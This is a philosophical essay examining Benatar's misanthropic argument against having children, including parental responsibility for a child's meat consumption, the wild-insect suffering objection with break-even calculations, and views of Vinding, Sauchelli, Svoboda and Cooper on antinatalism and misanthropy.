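Austin-Eames replies to Joona Räsänen, who argues that vegans should not have children because the children would suffer unnecessarily. Vegans can resist this by saying that most lives go well, but they cannot answer the misanthropic version that way. By Benatar's estimate, a woman who is vegan all her life spares about 1,690 animals. If she has one child who eats an average diet, the child will consume as many as she spared. Even if she shares the responsibility equally with the father, her share cancels half of that saving. For vegans who doubt that their children will stay vegan, this is a better reason to hesitate than Räsänen's.

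### Whether parents answer for what their children do

All this assumes that parents are to blame for the animals their child eats. But the child will grow up and choose her own meals. A murderer's mother may feel ashamed, but she is not guilty of the murder, because we do not usually blame people for what other adults freely do.

Visser raises this worry and replies that everyone has a duty to avoid inflicting harm. He compares having a child to drunk driving, which is wrong because of the risk even though many drunk drivers get home without hurting anyone. He adds that there would be an outcry if scientists released a virus as harmful as humanity. Neither comparison answers the objection, because the drunk driver does the damage himself and a virus makes no choices.

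A better comparison is with someone who lends his car to an obviously drunk friend. The friend chooses to drive and is to blame for the crash, but the lender is also to blame, because he supplied the car when he could easily see what was likely to happen. His blame depends on how predictable the harm was. Few parents have any reason to expect their child to kill someone, and if she does, the blame is hers. But parents in most countries can be nearly certain that their child will eat meat.

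Some harm involves no free choice by the child. Cory MacIver, in a chapter of *Permissible Progeny?*, argues that creating a person always creates new claims on natural resources. In Nelson's summary, the people who chose to procreate are responsible for the resources that a minimally decent life requires. This is persuasive, because nobody chooses to need food and shelter. Thomas Young had gone further in 2001. According to Smyth, he called having children "eco-gluttony" and could find no difference between a child and a shopping list of jet-skis, jacuzzis and an indoor tennis court. Smyth replies that Young has overlooked what children mean to their parents. That is a fair reply to the comparison with jet-skis, but it does not answer MacIver's point about responsibility, since a thing can be deeply meaningful and still use up what others need. Young's comparison also fails because a jet-ski's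 owner decides how much fuel it burns, while parents do not decide how often their grown-up daughter flies.

Parents' responsibility for the meat their child eats falls between their responsibility for her food in general and for her flights. They buy and cook meat for years before she has any real say. At the world average of 23.8 animals a year, she would eat about 380 by the age of sixteen, or fewer given children's smaller appetites. Her parents are as responsible for those as for the animals they eat themselves. The other 1,300 or so depend on her choices as an adult, though her parents will have done much to form her tastes.

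Parents should not be held fully responsible for all of those later animals. If a mother is fully responsible for everything her daughter eats, she is presumably also fully responsible for what the granddaughter her daughter chooses to have eats, and so on for every later generation. Her responsibility would then have no limit, extending even to meals eaten centuries after her death. The natural way to avoid this is to say that her responsibility diminishes with each free choice between her act and the harm. But the daughter's choice to go on eating meat is also free, so it must reduce the mother's responsibility too, even if it doesn't remove it.

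## Debate since 2021: wild animals and collective duty

The 1,690 animals in Benatar's argument are ones that people eat. Far more animals live in the wild, and people affect those too, mostly by clearing their habitats. Benatar counts this as harm. Some writers think it may instead be the greatest benefit humans bring to animals, because it prevents the births of vast numbers of animals whose lives would have been short and painful.

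### Whether people reduce suffering in nature

Brian Tomasik argues in an essay on his website Reducing Suffering that most of the world's animal suffering occurs in nature, from causes such as hunger, disease and predators. He thinks humans have plausibly reduced wild animal populations by 10% or more. If he is right, persuading people to have fewer children could increase total suffering. This conclusion depends on how many wild animals there are, whether they can suffer, whether their lives are bad on balance, and whether an additional person lowers their numbers in the long run.

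Insects dominate the calculation because there are so many of them. Common estimates of the number alive at any moment range from 10^18 (a billion billion) to 10^19. Even the lower estimate is over a hundred million insects per person. Spiders, mites and other arthropods add many more.

Nobody knows whether insects can suffer. Bumblebees will put up with more heat to reach sweeter sugar water, which suggests more than a simple reflex but doesn't prove that the heat hurts. Even if insects do suffer, their lives might still be good on balance. The usual argument that their lives are bad is that most of them die young. A female cod releases millions of eggs, and in a stable population about two of her offspring survive to breed. Many insects lay hundreds of eggs, so most of their offspring also die early. These deaths add up to an enormous amount of suffering if starving or being eaten is painful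 and if the larvae can already feel it. But even a short life can contain pleasures, and nobody has found a way to measure whether an insect's pleasures outweigh its suffering.

The long-run effect of humans on insect numbers is also unclear. Farmland and cities usually support fewer insects than the forests they replace, and pesticides kill many of those that remain. But a warmer climate might eventually increase insect numbers in places now too cold for most of them, and the species that survive mass extinctions tend to be small and quick to breed. Ecosystems recover slowly, however. Plankton communities remained unstable for about 1.8 million years after the extinction that killed the dinosaurs. Much of the fossil evidence concerns the number of species, which is a poor guide to the number of individuals because a few species can be extremely abundant.

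### How the answer changes with the weight of an insect

Tomasik estimates that a typical person prevents about 14 million insect-years of suffering every year. An insect-year is one insect living for a year, or twelve insects living for a month each. He estimates that each insect-year involves about ten painful deaths, so an American who lives for 79 years would prevent about 11 billion insect lives (14 million × 10 × 79). He describes the uncertainty as enormous.

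Dividing 10% of 10^18 insects among seven billion people gives about 14 million each, which matches the estimate. If Tomasik reached it this way, it is an average over everyone alive and may be a poor guide to the effect of one more person. For example, people cleared much of Europe's forest centuries ago, and another birth in Belgium will not repeat that clearing.

We have to set against this the 25 or so land animals that a typical American eats each year. Suppose that preventing one insect-year of suffering matters *w* times as much as sparing one farmed animal its life and slaughter. Measured in farmed animals, the suffering that one more American prevents each year, minus the suffering she causes, is then:

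14,000,000 × *w* − 25

This is zero when *w* is about 1/560,000.

| Weight of an insect-year relative to one farmed animal | Prevented | Caused | Net effect of one more American |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | 1,400 | 25 | much less suffering |
| 1/560,000 | 25 | 25 | no change |
| 1/10,000,000 | 1.4 | 25 | more suffering |

On these figures, a person could think that a chicken matters 100,000 times as much as a year of an insect's life and still conclude that the birth reduces suffering. If each American also ate 225 aquatic animals a year, and each mattered as much as a land animal, the break-even weight for a year of insect life would rise to about 1/56,000 of a land animal's.

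The result also depends on whether an additional person lowers or raises insect numbers, which is uncertain. Suppose there is a 60% chance that one more person lowers them by Tomasik's amount and a 40% chance that she raises them by the same amount. The expected reduction falls from 14 million insect-years to 2.8 million, and the break-even weight rises to about 1/112,000. At even odds, the expected effect on insects is zero, and only the effect on farmed animals remains. If more people mean more insects in the long run, and insect lives are bad, counting insects strengthens Benatar's case.

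Nobody can say with much confidence which row of the table is right. So if the misanthropic argument is about total suffering in the world, Benatar cannot establish it by counting the animals that people kill.

### Two ways to read the duty premise

The duty premise could mean either that people should not create beings who will do vast harm, or that they should do whatever minimises suffering from all sources.

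If the duty is to minimise suffering, the wild-animal objection is a fundamental challenge to the argument. The duty would reverse if the objection's empirical claims turned out to be true, and people would have a reason to have more children. The objection also applies to Benatar's 2006 remark that there would be far less suffering without humans.

Benatar's comparison with breeders fits the narrower reading better. If the destructive animals also trampled marshland and so prevented the births of billions of mosquitoes, most people would still condemn the breeders. They may think one shouldn't create dangerous creatures whatever the side effects, or they may not care about mosquitoes, and the example doesn't show which.

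In later remarks about wild animals, Benatar distinguishes two versions of antinatalism, which also favours the narrower reading. The first holds that it is wrong to bring sentient beings into existence. This does not usually apply to wild animals, because they are not moral agents and so do no wrong by breeding. The second holds that coming into existence has negative value, so it would be better if wild animals did not breed, and there may be some reason to prevent them from doing so. On the narrower reading, the duty premise concerns what moral agents bring into existence, so it gives nobody a duty to have children for the sake of insects.

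However, the objection can still apply at a later stage of the argument, because Benatar allows that enough offsetting good would defeat the duty. He can hardly deny, as an ordinary reader might, that it is good for insects never to exist, since his asymmetry argument implies that preventing a sentient insect's life is pure gain. He also cannot set this good aside as he does benefits to future people. He discounts those benefits because there would be no future people if everyone obeyed the duty, but there would still be future insects.

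Benatar's best remaining reply is that benefits to some victims don't justify harm to others. For example, a company may not poison one village's well even if the same chemical protects other villages from locusts. But this rule, like his comparison between one murder and two rescues, is about what people may do themselves, and it doesn't obviously cover what their children will do. So the narrower reading protects the presumption against having children, but not Benatar's further claim that hardly anything defeats it.

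### Rainforest beef

Some people who accept the objection think it gives antinatalists a reason to have children. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog tweeted that antinatalists who worry about wild animals should be "practical pro-natalist", because humans greatly reduce wild populations. In the Substack essay *Against Practical Pro-natalism*, the pseudonymous writer archon1410 replies that the same reasoning would support eating beef. Cattle ranching destroys large areas of the Amazon rainforest, which teems with insects. Tomasik has estimated that buying a kilogram of Brazilian beef prevents a median of 270,000 insect-years of suffering, and 5.8 million in expectation. A vegan who had children for the insects' sake should therefore eat rainforest beef as well. archon1410 finds that conclusion very silly and rejects the reasoning behind it.

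This will persuade vegans who share the reaction, but a person who cares only about total suffering may accept the conclusion about beef. Tomasik partly accepts it, since he recommends rainforest or grass-fed beef to anyone who insists on eating meat.

The essay also argues that someone who wants fewer insects should look for cheaper means than having a child, who costs about $297,000 to raise in the United States. archon1410 concedes that such means may be hard to find, since cows are unusually good at removing vegetation and children may have children of their own. Yet beef appears far cheaper on Tomasik's own figures. If a person prevents 14 million insect-years each year, a 79-year life prevents about 1.1 billion. By the median estimate, roughly four tonnes of Brazilian beef would prevent as many, at a cost of about $41,000 if beef is $10 a kilogram. By the expected value, 190 kilograms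 would be enough.

So nobody should have a child in order to reduce the number of insects, but hardly anybody does. For couples who want a child for other reasons, the question is whether fewer insects would help make up for the harm the child does. Cheaper ways to reduce insect numbers don't settle that question, because a reduction that is only a side effect of having a child could still count as a benefit.

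### Whether to campaign against births

In 2021 the discussion turned to how people who want to reduce suffering should use their time. In *Antinatalism and reducing suffering*, Magnus Vinding (2021) argues that persuading humans not to have children is unlikely to be among the best options. He takes the term "suspicious convergence" from a 2016 essay by Lewis, in which one speaker says that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When the other says that she mainly cares about human welfare, he replies that it is the best way to promote that too. Vinding thinks we should be equally suspicious if the best way to help all sentient beings happens to be the cause that antinatalists already favour.

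He also asks what difference one more campaigner would make. Benatar counts the animals that suffer when people destroy their habitat, but leaves out the animals that would have been born there. Vinding calls such a one-sided analysis deeply problematic. He thinks the long-term influence of our ideas probably matters more than the direct effects of any birth, and that antinatalists may do good by drawing attention to suffering. But there are many ways to influence the future, and he expects work aimed directly at preventing the worst outcomes to do more good. He suggests that antinatalists might be more effective if they argued for preventing births among wild animals.

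Tomasik thinks long-term effects could easily change the answer. Humans may reduce wild animal populations on Earth, but if they settle other planets they could spread suffering to lifeless places or create simulated minds that suffer. A larger human population might develop the technology sooner, which counts against having children. But Tomasik thinks how humane the settlers are matters more than when they leave. The children of antinatalists would probably care more than average about suffering, which counts in favour of antinatalists having them. Raising children takes time and money that parents could spend on reducing suffering, though, and he thinks this probably outweighs the other long-run effects for very active campaigners.

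These are mostly claims about priorities, and an act can be wrong even if campaigning against it is a poor choice. Campaigning against shoplifting is surely not among the best ways to reduce suffering, but shoplifting is still wrong. A couple can accept everything Vinding says about campaigns and still wonder whether they should have a child. Remaining childless hardly competes with other good causes, since it leaves the couple with more time and money for them. His point about the animals that are never born is relevant to their decision, but only as a reason to be unsure about the total effect.

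### Evils that no good can outweigh

All of these arguments involve weighing harms against benefits. Andrea Sauchelli's *Axiological pessimism, procreation and collective responsibility* (2025) offers an argument that largely avoids this weighing. Sauchelli defines axiological pessimism as the view that human existence is bad overall for humans because it causes a form of evil that no good can outweigh. Sauchelli concludes that humanity has a collective duty to end procreation, provided that doing so does not produce more of the same evil.

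Suppose soldiers torture a small child to death. Many people feel that no number of happy lives elsewhere could make up for this, and such things will probably go on happening as long as there are humans. Benatar has to argue that people do more harm than good, but for Sauchelli the amount of good makes no difference. Since the pessimism in Sauchelli's argument concerns what is bad for humans, the argument also doesn't depend on the moral weight of chickens or insects. This lets it avoid the wild-animal objection, but it gives up Benatar's strongest evidence.

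The claim that no good can outweigh certain evils seems to imply that people must not light candles at dinner, because a few houses will burn down and some children will die in agony. Hardly anyone accepts this, even though the benefit of candlelight is trivial. A defender of the claim could reply that a small risk of a terrible evil differs from the evil itself. But across a whole country the deaths are close to certain, just as cruelty is close to certain across a whole species.

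Sauchelli's proviso matters because stopping all births at once could cause terrible suffering. Eighty years later, everyone alive would be at least eighty, with nobody younger to grow food or nurse the sick. A gradual decline would avoid some of this but create more victims. If each generation were half the size of the one before, the later generations together would still contain about as many people as the first. The proviso also rules out violent methods. The philosopher Todd May faces a similar difficulty in a book on whether humans should go extinct. According to Daily Philosophy's *Better for Us if You Leave Now*, he rules out nuclear war because it would do too much damage to animals and nature, and considers a case in which people inexplicably become unable to reproduce.

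### From a duty of humanity to a duty of parents

Benatar infers what each person should do from what the species does, while Sauchelli's conclusion is about what humanity should do collectively. Showing what a collective duty requires of each person in the group takes further argument.

Humanity might have a collective duty to stop procreating without each couple having a duty to abstain. Suppose ten people on a beach could save a swimmer by forming a chain. Together they ought to do it, but if nine refuse, the tenth cannot save him alone, and her duty is at most to plead with the others. Similarly, one couple cannot end procreation by abstaining, and coordination is harder for humanity because it has eight billion members and no means of deciding anything together. Perhaps the couple ought instead to argue for ending procreation. They could do this while raising a family, though few people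 would listen to them.

Remaining childless is less futile than wading in alone, because it prevents whatever evil the child would have suffered or caused. But the couple would have this reason even without a collective duty, and its strength depends on how likely one child is to suffer or cause such evil. So Smyth's objection that Benatar tells prospective parents about everyone's children rather than their own still applies.

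A defender of the collective duty might compare procreation with slavery. If a society has a duty to abolish slavery, a man who buys one slave can't excuse himself by saying that slavery will continue whatever he does. That is because he wrongs the slave he buys. The comparison therefore works only if parents wrong somebody by having a child, which is what the argument was supposed to establish. Sauchelli's collective duty may be a more accurate conclusion from the record of the species, but it does not by itself determine what a couple should do.

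### Condemning humanity and ending it

Even if humanity has a collective duty to prevent these evils, it could in principle do so by behaving better. Philosophers who defend misanthropy disagree about how to respond to human wrongdoing. In a conversation with Morgan in the magazine *The Philosopher*, Ian James Kidd defines misanthropy as "the systematic condemnation of the moral character of humankind".

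Toby Svoboda (2022), in *A Philosophical Defense of Misanthropy*, imagines a probe that finds an intelligent species destroying life on a distant planet. Its members know what they are doing and could stop with manageable sacrifice, but most prefer short-term benefits. Svoboda thinks we would condemn them, and that we should judge ourselves in much the same way. If a rodent-like species did the same damage, we would regret it but not blame the rodents.

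The duty premise makes no such distinction. Benatar's argument would also apply to the rodents, since someone who breeds them adds to the harm whether or not the rodents are to blame for it. A misanthropic verdict on human character is therefore not strictly necessary for the misanthropic argument. It isn't sufficient either, because hypocrisy and vanity may be serious vices without causing vast suffering.

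Svoboda also defends an asymmetry of his own, according to which a bad deed carries more moral weight than a good deed even when the harm and the benefit are equal. This helps Benatar condemn the species. It doesn't help him show prospective parents who are concerned about the effects of having a child that human good fails to offset human harm, because it concerns how to judge the people who cause those effects, not the effects themselves.

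If humans are to blame because they could act differently, reform must be possible. The duty premise requires only that reform is unlikely, so a misanthrope can consistently hold that humans could reform but won't. Svoboda is similarly pessimistic about moral progress. He describes a reasonable misanthropist as "not given to pro-creation" but as someone who still tries to improve matters when dealing with others, and insists that our moral obligations remain in force. He presents this as a perfectly reasonable way to live, a weaker claim than that everyone has a duty to remain childless.

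David E. Cooper, in *Animals and Misanthropy* (2018), bases his misanthropy on how people treat animals. Benatar praised the book as a defence of "a gentle but uncompromising misanthropy", but Cooper draws a different practical lesson. Kidd explains in *Animals, Misanthropy, and Humanity* that Cooper rejects large projects for transforming humanity, including radical reductions in population, because he thinks they rest on fantasy or hubris. Cooper prefers what he calls quietism, making modest changes to one's own life, such as tending a garden or paying attention to birds. Critics will complain that this does little for the animals in factory farms. Cooper replies that he is not giving up on action, only concentrating on "what one can sensibly hope to achieve oneself".

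Cooper's objection applies to plans to end procreation worldwide, and so to any attempt to carry out Sauchelli's collective duty. It has much less force against a couple who decide not to have a child, because they can carry out that decision by themselves, without a theory of how to transform humanity.
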